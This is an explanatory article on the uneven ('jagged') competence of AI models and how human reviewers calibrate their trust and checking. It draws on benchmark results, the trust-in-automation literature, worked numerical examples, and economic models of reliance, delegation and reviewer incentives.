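# Uneven ("jagged") AI competence and how far human overseers trust it

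## What uneven competence is and what calibrated trust requires

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often do well on some tasks and badly on others that people judge equally hard. Researchers call this uneven or "jagged" competence. It matters most to overseers, or reviewers, who decide whether to accept, check, correct or reject what a model produces. They seldom have time to check everything, so they have to guess where the errors are.

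Uneven competence does harm mainly when the tasks a model gets right and the tasks it gets wrong look alike to the person overseeing it. A pocket calculator is far more uneven than any language model, but nobody is misled because everyone knows it only does arithmetic. Among people, success at one task is a fair guide to success at related tasks (someone who can teach calculus can presumably add fractions). A reviewer who assumes the same of a model will sometimes be badly wrong.

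Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues introduced the metaphor of a jagged frontier in 2023, and their paper on an experiment with management consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, made the term known. The paper describes the limit of what AI can do as an irregular line, with tasks that seem similarly difficult on opposite sides of it. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence" in a post on X. He was puzzled that the best models of the day could solve complex mathematical problems yet would say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

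Jagged intelligence is a property of the model alone. The related term "capability frontier" refers to the boundary between tasks on which using the model improves results and tasks on which it worsens them, which also depends on the user. If a model gets a task right 80% of the time, that task probably lies inside the frontier for a novice who would get it right 60% of the time alone, but it may well lie outside for an expert who would get it right 95% of the time.

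### Unevenness in late 2026

The models of late 2026 no longer make many mistakes with decimals, but they fail at other tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera, and tested them on ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

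Astra's 61% success rate describes its abilities poorly because its results varied so much by task. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings, and walking the robot to a goal. Every other model in the test also succeeded in every navigation episode. Astra failed all 10 laundry episodes, and no model finished an episode with even one item in the washing machine. On the other five tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 episodes. One of those tasks was putting a dish into a dishwasher rack, which all the models together managed in five of 90 episodes.

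Someone who had watched the robot seat a part on a moving cart would probably trust it with a shirt too. A roboticist might not, because cloth is notoriously hard for robots to handle, so whether competence looks uneven depends on what the observer expects. Ten episodes per task is a small sample, so a model with a true success rate of 80% would still score ten out of ten about one time in nine. But sampling error of this kind could not produce a string of perfect scores and a zero if the robot were equally able at every task.

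A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can change with the test setup even when the tasks stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one test setup and 70.3% with another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed a wider gap, 97.5% against 49.8%.

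The difference is the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post about the previous version of Astra by the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes the two harnesses. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. When ARC Prize lowered the older Astra's reasoning effort from high to medium, its score fell from 54.8% to 38.6% on the standard harness, but only from 99.9% to 98.4% with the adapter.

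These gaps puzzled even OpenAI, which built the model. In July 2026, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored low even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in graph theory. The score tripled when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on a setting that condenses long conversations. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

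So what looked like a missing skill was partly a lack of memory. That is good news for developers but little help to a reviewer, who may know which model a product uses but not how the product handles memory. The reviewer has to judge the reliability of the model together with its setup, and two products that use the same model can differ by thirty points.

Some gaps are harder to measure. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is very poor at working out what the user wanted. He bases this on his own use and on other users' comments, which were mostly negative. The same post quotes a benchmark result that seems to conflict with his complaint. On the alignment part of a test called GDPx, Astra scored four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting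 and did not leak personal data. Perhaps both are true, since a model can be careful about permissions and still misread an assignment.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a more general account of where AI is weak. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Results on verifiable tasks have been very strong. For example, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But when Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. These are first results, and the team intends to repeat the work with newer models. So far, the results are better evidence that the chasm exists than that it is growing, which would take measurements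 over time to show.

If the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe is real, models are least reliable on the tasks whose outputs are hardest to check, which is where a reviewer will be most tempted to rely on trust. Checking a program against a set of tests takes little time or effort, as does checking a proof by computer. A research paper takes much more, because somebody competent has to read it closely and perhaps redo the analysis.

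### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Engineers and psychologists were studying trust in machines long before language models, mostly in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in control rooms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that later work relies on most, treats trust as an attitude. It is a person's expectation that the machine will help achieve their goals in a situation that is uncertain and where they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, what the person then does with the machine. Trust guides reliance, especially when the system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, but does not fully determine it. An editor may trust a model's translations and still reread every line because the publisher insists, while another may distrust them but send them out unread because a deadline is minutes away.

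Lee and See mostly write as if people either engage an automatic system or switch it off, though they admit this is a simplification because reliance often comes in degrees. A reviewer of written output, for example, can accept a text unread, skim it, check three figures out of thirty, or redo the whole thing. A questionnaire measures trust, which is an attitude, while a log of accepted outputs measures reliance, which is a behaviour. The results may differ, since a warning label might well change people's answers to the questionnaire while they go on clicking "accept" as before.

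Overreliance is accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or redoing it when it is right. The older literature has a similar pair of terms, misuse and disuse. In Lee and See's account, people misuse automation when they inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on it inappropriately, and disuse it when they reject what it can do. Overreliance as defined here is narrower because it depends on the outcome. If a source is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who accepts the one wrong output has overrelied, even if accepting it was reasonable. Rates over many outputs are therefore more informative than any single case.

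The rate at which a reviewer accepts wrong outputs should be read together with the rate at which they reject right ones. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 90 of them right. A reviewer who accepts everything accepts 10 wrong outputs and rejects no right ones. A reviewer who rejects half at random will, on average, accept only 5 wrong outputs but reject 45 right ones. The second reviewer is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. Better discrimination can reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas becoming more suspicious of all outputs reduces one kind and increases the other.

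Automation bias and complacency are two ways people slide into overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information contradicts it. Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has seemed reliable. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* off Nantucket in 1995 had elements of each. The cable to the ship's satellite-navigation antenna had come loose, and the autopilot went on steering by estimated positions. The officers were complacent because for more than a day they did not properly compare those positions with the second, independent positioning system a few steps away on the bridge. Shortly before the grounding, lookouts reported lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the officer on watch took no action. This looks more like automation bias, because the officer had now been given the contradicting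 evidence.

Usage is not always this precise. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, for instance, describes inappropriate reliance as a form of automation bias. The narrower sense is more useful here because a person who never looks needs a reason or a prompt to look, while a person who looks and then defers to the machine needs a different remedy.

A reviewer who checks a very reliable system less often may be using their time well, so it can be unfair to call this "complacency". Reduced checking becomes a mistake when the system's real error rate and the harm an error could cause justify more checking than the reviewer does. Uneven competence makes this mistake easy to commit, because a reviewer can develop well-founded confidence in a model on some tasks and then carry it over to tasks where the model is less reliable.

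### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's actual capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a system is 99% reliable on one kind of task and 54% reliable on another. If a user rates it "very good" on the first and "quite good" on the second, the user's trust has poor resolution because it barely reflects the large difference in reliability.

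Specificity concerns what a person's trust applies to. Functional specificity is low when the person has one opinion of the whole system and high when they have separate opinions of its parts and modes. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes as the system does from one moment or situation to the next. A person's trust can have specificity without much resolution, or resolution without much specificity. For example, a user might have specific trust with almost no resolution if they hold separate opinions of a model's legal summaries, code and arithmetic but rate all of them at about 90%.

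Lee and See wrote about autopilots and process control, where an engineer can usually list the functions and modes. No such list exists for a language model, so the user has to invent the categories, and the obvious ones (law, code, arithmetic) may each mix tasks the model does well with tasks it does badly. In the humanoid test, "household robot tasks" would have been a sensible category, but it would have grouped watering the plants with laundry, where performance was very poor. Temporal specificity is also hard to apply, because the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a change to the harness can alter a model's performance while its name stays the same.

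Much of the later literature uses "calibrated trust" for the ideal as a whole. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of highly automated driving, defines it as trust that corresponds exactly with the system's objective capabilities and actual performance, with neither misuse nor disuse. This definition works well enough for a system that does one thing. When reliability varies from task to task, a person's trust could match the system's average performance but not its performance on any particular task. Reviewers therefore need a stricter standard, under which trust is calibrated only if it matches the model's reliability on the task at hand. Meeting this standard takes specificity and resolution as well as a correct average.

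### A hundred tasks and twenty checks

An invented example shows how much the stricter standard matters. A model does 100 tasks and gets 90 right. It is 99% reliable on 80 of the tasks, with 0.8 expected errors, and 54% reliable on the other 20, with 9.2 expected errors. The reviewer has time to check 20 tasks, and each check is assumed to find any error present.

Suppose a reviewer believes that the model is right 90% of the time on every kind of task. That is correct on average, but it gives the reviewer no reason to check one task rather than another. If the reviewer checks 20 of 100 tasks at random, they will catch a fifth of the errors on average, or 2 out of 10. A reviewer who knows which 20 tasks the model is weak on can check those and catch 9.2. Catching that many with random checks would take 92 of them.

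If *k* of the 20 checks go to the weak group and the rest to the strong group, the expected number of errors caught is 0.46*k* + 0.01(20 − *k*), or 0.2 + 0.45*k*. Moving one check from a strong task to a weak one raises that number by 0.45.

| Where the 20 checks go | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| All to the strong group | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| At random | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Half to each group | 4.7 | 5.3 |
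| All to the weak group | 9.2 | 0.8 |

A reviewer ends up in the top row of the table by checking the tasks that look hard when the model is strong on those and weak on the ones that look easy. The result is ten times worse than choosing tasks at random, even though the model is just as reliable and the reviewer just as diligent.

Statisticians grade weather forecasts with a score that can also measure the difference between the reviewers. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the model was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. The reviewer who says 90% for everything has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The reviewer who says 99% for the strong tasks and 54% for the weak ones has an expected score of 0.0576. Both are calibrated in the forecasters' sense, because the model is right as often as each stated percentage implies. The whole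 difference of 0.0324 is resolution, and it equals the variance of the model's reliability across the tasks: 0.8 × 0.09² + 0.2 × 0.36².

A belief can also be wrong about the model's average accuracy and still serve the reviewer well. A reviewer who thinks the model is right on 80% of the strong tasks and 30% of the weak ones puts its average at 70%, which is 20 points too low. This reviewer still checks the weak group first and still catches 9.2 errors, because only the order of checking matters when the number of checks is fixed.

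The actual levels of risk matter again when the reviewer can choose how many checks to make. A check is then worth making if the chance of an error, times the damage an undetected error does, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose an undetected error does damage equivalent to the effort of five checks. A reviewer who sees a 10% risk everywhere expects each check to prevent damage equivalent to only half a check, so makes none, lets all 10 errors through and loses the equivalent of 50 checks. Checking only the weak group would have taken 20 checks, and the remaining errors would have done damage equivalent to 4 more. If an undetected error instead does damage equivalent to 20 checks, the same reviewer, with the same belief, checks all 100 tasks. Checking only the weak group would have brought the total to 36, including the damage from missed errors. Although the reviewer's average is exactly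 correct, it leads to far too little checking in the first case and far too much in the second.

The example makes the reviewer's task easier than it would be in practice, in two ways. Real checks miss some errors. If each check found an error only 70% of the time, the best possible catch would fall from 9.2 errors to about 6.4. A model's work also doesn't arrive sorted into a strong pile and a weak one, a problem that the economist Joshua Gans has since modelled formally.

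## Mathematical models of users and reviewers who cannot see where a model fails

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats uneven competence as an information problem. The user has a rough idea from benchmarks or colleagues of how good an AI is overall, but cannot tell how good it is at the task at hand. Gans works out when such a user should rely on the AI at all, and how much they would gain by seeing where it is weak. Other researchers have modelled the reviewer, who already has the AI's output and must decide how hard to check it.

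Mathematical models like these can show that an effect is possible, because it follows from assumptions that anyone can inspect. This is useful when the effect is surprising, such as a better AI making a team perform worse. The size of the effect in a real workplace depends on quantities that someone would have to measure, so the models alone can't establish it.

### Known points and the gaps between them

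Gans represents tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that varies randomly along the line, following a Brownian path. The difference between the answers to two tasks has a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance equal to the distance between them. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but the path is so rough that even a short step can change the answer noticeably.

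The AI knows the correct answer at some points, which lie at random along the line with an average density of λ per unit of length (a Poisson process). For any other task, it draws a straight line between the known answers on either side and reads off the value, which is the best guess anyone could make from those points. If the two known points are a distance *X* apart and the task lies a distance *d* from the left one, the error variance (the expected squared error) is

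*d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

At distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the error variance is *d* − *d*²/*X*. It is zero at the known points and highest in the middle of the gap, where it reaches *X*/4. Over the whole gap, *d* averages *X*/2 and *d*² averages *X*²/3, so the error variance averages *X*/2 − *X*/3 = *X*/6. The average error variance is therefore higher in longer gaps, and the user can see neither the gaps nor the known points.

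The average gap is 1/λ long, but a task that lands at random on the line falls, on average, in a longer gap, because long gaps take up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. For example, if buses come every ten minutes on average but irregularly, people who turn up at random wait more than five minutes on average, because more of them arrive during the long intervals.

With randomly placed points, the gap around a task is on average twice as long as the average gap. The expected distance from any task to the next known point is 1/λ on each side, so the gap has a mean length of 2/λ. (Gans gets the same result from the density of the gap's length, λ²*x*e^(−λ*x*).) The average error variance the user meets is a sixth of that mean length, or 1/(3λ).

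Relying on the AI for a task has a payoff of 1 − σ²/*q*, where σ² is the error variance at that task, and doing without the AI has a payoff of 0. The parameter *q* is the error variance at which the AI stops being worth using. It is larger when mistakes do less harm or are easier to catch. A user who cannot see σ² has to go by the average payoff, 1 − 1/(3λ*q*), and so should adopt the AI only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). A user who assumed that their tasks fall in gaps of average length would put the threshold at 1/(6λ), and might adopt an AI with twice the error variance they can tolerate. Gans suspects that firms make this mistake when managers buy an AI based on its benchmark scores and leave the workers to discover the long gaps.

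Gans illustrates the paradox with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of 6 metres and rely on the engineer's figure of 5 metres, they will cross a bridge they ought to avoid.

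Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, so the walker who could tolerate 6 metres can now cross. The walker's average falls to 3.4 metres, which is still 36% above the plain average of 2.5. Gans thinks this gap helps explain why AI systems keep failing in surprising ways while their benchmark scores improve. It can only be part of the explanation, because in the model extra known points never increase the error at any task and usually reduce it.

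The placement of new pylons matters a good deal. Adding one in the middle of each 8-metre span lowers the walker's average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, almost as low as doubling the pylons does. Adding one in each 2-metre span lowers it only to 6.6. The plain average is 3.3 metres either way, so a developer whose benchmark counts every span equally has no reason to fix the long ones first.

### Does the benchmark flatter the AI?

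Gans compares benchmark results with users' experience by assuming that the benchmark gives every gap equal weight, while users' tasks fall evenly along the line. The error variance users meet is then 1 + CV² times the benchmark's figure, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. This factor is 1 for evenly spaced points, 1.36 for the bridge and 2 for points placed at random. If the benchmark samples tasks as users do, the discrepancy disappears however uneven the AI is. Gans recommends sampling this way or reweighting the scores by how often each kind of task comes up.

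Real benchmarks vary in how well they fit the first assumption. Gans goes through several in an appendix. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older tests of language understanding, fit it well because they weight their tasks roughly equally. Chatbot Arena ranks AIs on prompts that its users supply, which is much closer to sampling as users do. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, targets weak spots, so a low score might well make an AI look worse than it is in ordinary use.

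The assumption about users is shakier. Developers train AI systems largely on what people have written, and people write most about what they often deal with, so the known points probably cluster where users' tasks do. A walker who spent 80% of the time on the short spans would have an average of 3.2 metres, so the engineer's 5 metres would be too pessimistic. The model therefore leaves open whether benchmarks overstate or understate AI competence. But users could not tell from even a perfectly accurate average which tasks to hand over.

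### The value of seeing where the AI is weak

If the user can see σ² before each decision, they use the AI only where σ² is below *q*. In Gans's model, the results depend only on *R* = 3λ*q*, the error variance the user can tolerate divided by the average they encounter. His formulas give the values below, on a scale where a flawless AI would be worth 1.

| *R* | Payoff from using the AI for everything | Payoff from using it only where σ² is below *q* | Share of tasks handed over in the second case |
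|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |

At *R* = 0.5, the AI has twice the error variance the user can tolerate, so a user who must use it on every task or none should not use it. But it is good enough on about a third of tasks, and a user who could tell which ones would benefit from using it there. At *R* = 2, the AI is good enough to use on every task, and knowing where it is weak adds only 0.05.

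Compared with a blind user's best option, which may be to refuse, the gain is 0.18, 0.34 and 0.05. It is greatest at *R* = 1, where blind use just breaks even. Gans similarly expects mandatory checks that reveal the local error variance to be most valuable when a system is almost good enough. The table also implies that at *R* = 2, a check isn't worth making on every task if it takes up more than a twentieth of the value of a flawless answer.

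### Learning the map

Nobody sees σ² directly, so users have to learn by experience where the AI is reliable. Gans models a user who starts with a belief about which tasks resemble each other. The user tests the AI on one task at a time, always choosing the task they are least sure about, and gets a noisy reading of its reliability each time. He proves that, after an initial phase, the user's greatest remaining uncertainty about any task is at most proportional to γ/*t*, where *t* is the number of tests and γ is the most that *t* tests could reveal about the AI's reliability across all tasks.

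This bound falls more slowly with testing when more features of a task matter. For one standard family of moderately smooth maps, and ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound takes about four times as many tests if three features matter and 32 times as many if twelve do. This fits the common experience that people learn what an AI can do much faster in a narrow routine with fixed templates than in open-ended work.

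Gans calls the theorem a "speed limit on mastery", which is a little misleading. Its upper bound on remaining uncertainty guarantees that a systematic tester learns at least this fast, but doesn't rule out faster learning. The theorem's assumptions give better reasons to expect slow learning. The tester is willing to try the AI on any task, even where a failure would be dangerous, and has a sensible idea of which tasks are alike. Neither may be true of real users. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), for example, people who expected an AI to struggle with whatever humans find hard could keep that mistaken belief even after many observations.

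Cautious users may even stop learning altogether, which Gans calls the abstention trap. Suppose a lawyer stops using an AI for legal research after finding that it invents case citations. If a new version fixes the problem, the lawyer won't find out, because they get feedback only on the tasks they hand over. Gans proves that if experience with one task gives no information about sufficiently different ones, an improvement on tasks that different from any the user has tried has no value to them until they try those tasks. Improvements close to tasks they already hand over are more useful, because better results than expected there make neighbouring tasks look safer too.

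The user in Gans's model could escape the trap by running the new version on a task the old one failed, then checking the output and discarding it. They stay trapped because they never do this. Gans also assumes that an update never makes the AI worse at anything, which rules out a good reason for sticking to familiar tasks. If updates can make the AI worse at some tasks, a user with outdated beliefs about its abilities will also keep relying on it for those tasks, although they will at least get feedback there.

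### When an average stops all checking

A reviewer faces the same problem after the AI has produced its output. Suppose a check costs 1 and finds any error, and a missed error costs 50. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1/50, or 2%. Suppose also that the AI fails 20% of the time on 4% of tasks and 0.2% of the time on the rest. Its average error rate is 0.04 × 20% + 0.96 × 0.2% = 0.992%, or about 1%.

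A reviewer who knows only the average error rate estimates that leaving an output unchecked costs about half as much as checking it, and so checks nothing. On average, 9.92 errors then get through per 1,000 outputs, at a cost of 496. A reviewer who could identify the 40 weak tasks would check only those, for a total cost of 136 (40 for the checks and 96 for the 1.92 errors expected among the other 960 outputs).

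| What the reviewer checks | Checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9.92 | 496 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The 40 weak tasks | 40 | 1.92 | 136 |
| The 40 weak tasks and 200 others | 240 | 1.52 | 316 |

The last row represents a crude warning signal that flags every weak task but also flags 200 strong ones by mistake. Five out of six warnings are false alarms, yet checking the flagged outputs is still far better than checking nothing. The signal could flag up to 400 strong tasks before the error rate among flagged outputs fell to 2%, at which point checking them all would no longer be worthwhile. A signal that missed some of the weak tasks would be less useful.

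If the reviewer had no signal and looked for the weak tasks by checking 100 tasks at random, they would find no errors 37% of the time, and on average only four of the checks would fall on weak tasks.

Improving the AI can make things worse for whoever bears the damage from its errors. Suppose the previous version failed on the same 20% of weak tasks but on 1.5% of strong ones. Its average error rate was 2.24%, so the reviewer checked everything and caught all 22 or so errors. The new version makes about 10 errors, but the reviewer no longer checks, so all of them reach the client. The reviewer's total cost falls from 1,000 to 496, which makes the change an improvement by that measure, though the client may disagree.

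If the loss from a missed error were a little over 100 instead of 50, the same reviewer would check everything, as in the earlier example of a hundred tasks. How far averages mislead actual reviewers depends on the losses from their errors and how their AI's failures cluster, neither of which can be derived mathematically.

### Paying for vigilance

Unlike the reviewer in the example, an employee usually doesn't bear the consequences of missed errors, so the employer has to give them a reason to check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the school. They find that the pay needed to keep a reviewer vigilant rises sharply as the AI improves and errors become rarer, and call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

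A simplified model shows why the bonus needed to motivate checking grows as the AI's error rate falls. Suppose checking an output takes effort the reviewer values at *e*, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and the employer pays a bonus *b* for each correct output. A reviewer who doesn't check still gets the bonus with probability 1 − *p*. Checking raises that probability by *p*, so it is worth the effort only if *pb* is at least *e*, or *b* is at least *e*/*p*. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the bonus must be at least ten times *e*. At 1%, it must be at least a hundred times *e*, and the employer pays it on every output, though nearly all of them would have been correct without checking.

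If the employer paid *e*/*p* for each error caught, instead of for each right output, the expected bill would be only *e* per output. But somebody would then have to confirm that each reported error was real, and a reviewer with nothing to report for weeks might start to find errors that aren't there. An employer could also cut the basic wage to offset the bonus, but only up to a limit.

According to Wharton, a rational employer may respond to the paradox by delaying adoption, by giving up on review and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The idea that human effort should influence the choice of AI is older. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a framework by the economist Susan Athey that already included a category of "unreliable AI" whose mistakes people catch. More surprisingly, Bastani and Cachon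 find that an organisation does better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others than with one that is equally reliable at everything. As long as reviewers can see which tasks are weak, they can concentrate on those, where errors are common enough to be worth looking for.

### Overestimating a better AI

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who wants to check the right amount but misjudges how good the AI is. The worker has a fixed amount of time *C*. Each project takes a setup time *t*₀, after which the AI attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−α*s*), where *s* is the AI's size on a logarithmic scale and α is how well size translates into success at this kind of work. The worker then reviews the output for time *t* and, if it is wrong, fixes it with probability 1 − e^(−*t*).

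A project fails only if both the AI and the worker fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−α*s*−*t*). More review per project leaves time for fewer projects, and the worker chooses *t* to maximise the expected number of successes:

(1 − e^(−α*s*−*t*)) × *C*/(*t* + *t*₀).

The best choice satisfies *t* + *t*₀ + 1 = e^(α*s*+*t*), or is zero once the AI is good enough. If the worker knows α, a larger AI never does harm. The worker reviews less, takes on more projects and completes more of them.

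In practice the worker can look up which AI they are using but has to guess α. The table shows a case calculated from Qi and Wang's formulas, with *C* = 100, *t*₀ = 1 and a worker who believes α is three times its true value. Each AI has twice the *s* of the one above it.

| AI | Its true success rate | Success rate the worker expects | Successful projects if the worker judged it correctly | Successful projects with the overestimate |
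|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Small | 10.9% | 29.3% | 33.6 | 32.1 |
| Medium | 20.6% | 50.0% | 35.7 | 20.6 |
| Large | 37.0% | 75.0% | 41.3 | 37.0 |

With the medium AI, the worker expects a 50% success rate, decides that review isn't worth the time, and rushes through 100 projects, of which about 21 succeed. Working alone, they would have completed 32. The medium AI's own success rate is nearly double the small AI's, but the team's output is more than a third lower. The large AI is good enough to make up for the missing review, so output recovers. Qi and Wang prove that such a dip always appears once the overestimate is large enough. In this example, overestimating α by a factor of about 1.8 is enough to make the team do worse than the worker alone at the AI size where the worker stops reviewing.

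Underestimating the AI shrinks the gains from a larger one but never reverses them. The difference between overestimating and underestimating the AI is even greater for the firm's profit. The firm pays for every AI attempt, so when an overconfident worker rushes through too many projects, profit falls more steeply than output. A mildly sceptical worker may benefit the firm, because the extra time they spend on each project keeps the AI bill down.

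All the projects in this model are alike, so the damage comes from misjudging the AI's average ability and would occur even if the AI were equally competent at every task. Uneven competence is one reason the misjudgment persists. Qi and Wang argue that feedback that varies from task to task makes it hard to infer how capable an AI is, and that a new version often arrives before the worker has learned how capable the old one is. Vafa and colleagues derive a similar result more directly from unevenness, showing that a better model can do worse in use because people deploy it on the wrong tasks.

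The model also assumes that a failed project is worth zero and does no harm, so even a well-informed worker in the example stops reviewing once the AI succeeds half the time. That would be alarming in a hospital. A penalty for failures would keep the worker reviewing for longer, but it would also make each unreviewed failure worse, so its effect on the dip is not obvious. Some cases of overestimation also don't fit the mechanism. Qi and Wang cite a trial in which experienced developers expected AI tools to speed them up but took longer, whereas the worker in their model errs by going too fast.

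### Supervisors who never find out

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows that a supervisor can work with a machine for a long time without finding out how good it is, even if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. In the paper's example, a doctor decides, with a machine's advice, whether to perform a biopsy. The biopsy result shows whether the machine was right, but if the doctor doesn't perform one, nobody finds out, at least for the time being. The doctor therefore learns about the machine only from the cases in which they act, and because the stakes are high, they choose what seems best for each patient rather than what would teach them most about the machine.

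In some conditions, the doctor in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* never settles whether the machine is better than they are, and keeps overruling it regularly without ever ignoring it completely. In other conditions, the doctor may become convinced that the machine is better when it isn't. ESMT Berlin's account of the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, concludes that people who keep overriding an algorithm are not necessarily averse to algorithms, and that they may be unable to tell from their work whether the algorithm is any good.

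This is worse than the abstention trap because a supervisor can consult the machine every day and still not learn whether it is better than they are. With an uneven AI, the answer differs between kinds of cases, so the supervisor has to judge each kind separately, using only a fraction of an already incomplete record.

### Delegation that feeds on itself

The models so far hold the human's own ability fixed, but *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) lets it change. A learner with skill θ between 0 and 1 hands over a fraction *p* of their tasks to an AI with skill θ_a. The learner's skill grows with practice on the tasks they keep and decays with the tasks they hand over, at a relative rate Δ. The learner raises *p* when the AI does better than they do and lowers it when the AI does worse.

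If *p* never changed, skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. When *p* responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. The learner either becomes fully skilled and hands over nothing, or hands over everything and loses the skill. Which outcome they reach depends on where they start, and near the boundary a small difference can change it. With θ_a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, for instance, a learner exactly as good as the AI keeps their skill if they start by handing over slightly less than a third of their tasks, and loses it if they start with slightly more.

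A better AI moves the boundary so that more learners end up without the skill. With θ_a = 0.8, a learner who matches the AI risks this outcome once they delegate more than 11% of their tasks. Short-term results don't reveal the risk, because delegation can at first improve the performance of a learner who starts out worse than the AI. Overestimating the AI also enlarges the set of starting points from which learners end up without the skill.

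Huang and Vishnoi show that only the AI's average loss matters in their model, and because they square each shortfall, large failures weigh heavily. An AI that is perfect at half the tasks and useless at the other half counts as having a skill of 0.29, while one that is mediocre at all of them counts as having 0.5. A jagged AI is therefore less tempting to rely on than an even one with the same average skill. But the learner in this model hands over tasks without regard to which ones the AI does well. A learner who could choose would see mostly the AI's successes and might well hand over more.

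In the basic model, nobody studies the AI's work, but a reviewer does and presumably learns something from it. A variant lets the learner gain skill from the AI's outputs at a rate β. In the bad outcome, the learner still delegates everything but no longer loses all skill, settling instead at β/(β + Δ) times the AI's skill, where Δ is the rate of skill decay. This is half the AI's skill if learning and decay are equally fast. It is always below the AI's level, and a reviewer with so little skill will struggle to catch the AI's mistakes.

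## Experiments on how people predict where an AI will succeed

People who hand a task to an AI, or accept its output unread, are in effect predicting that it will get the task right. The mathematical models rest on assumptions about how people make this prediction. Experimenters can measure it by asking people how likely an AI is to answer a question correctly and comparing their estimates with its actual answers. People mostly judge an AI by rules that work for judging other people, so their estimates are less accurate when the AI gets different questions wrong than a person would.

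### What one answer tells people about the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people conclude about a language model from a single answer. They describe the rule people follow with a "human generalization function", *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), which is the probability a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered another question, *x*′.

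Respondents to the online survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and estimated the first one again, so any change between the two estimates came from that one answer. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions, and the survey never named a model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of puzzles that were difficult for language models of the time. The dataset contains 18,972 judgements, including 492 that each combine answers from at least eight people.

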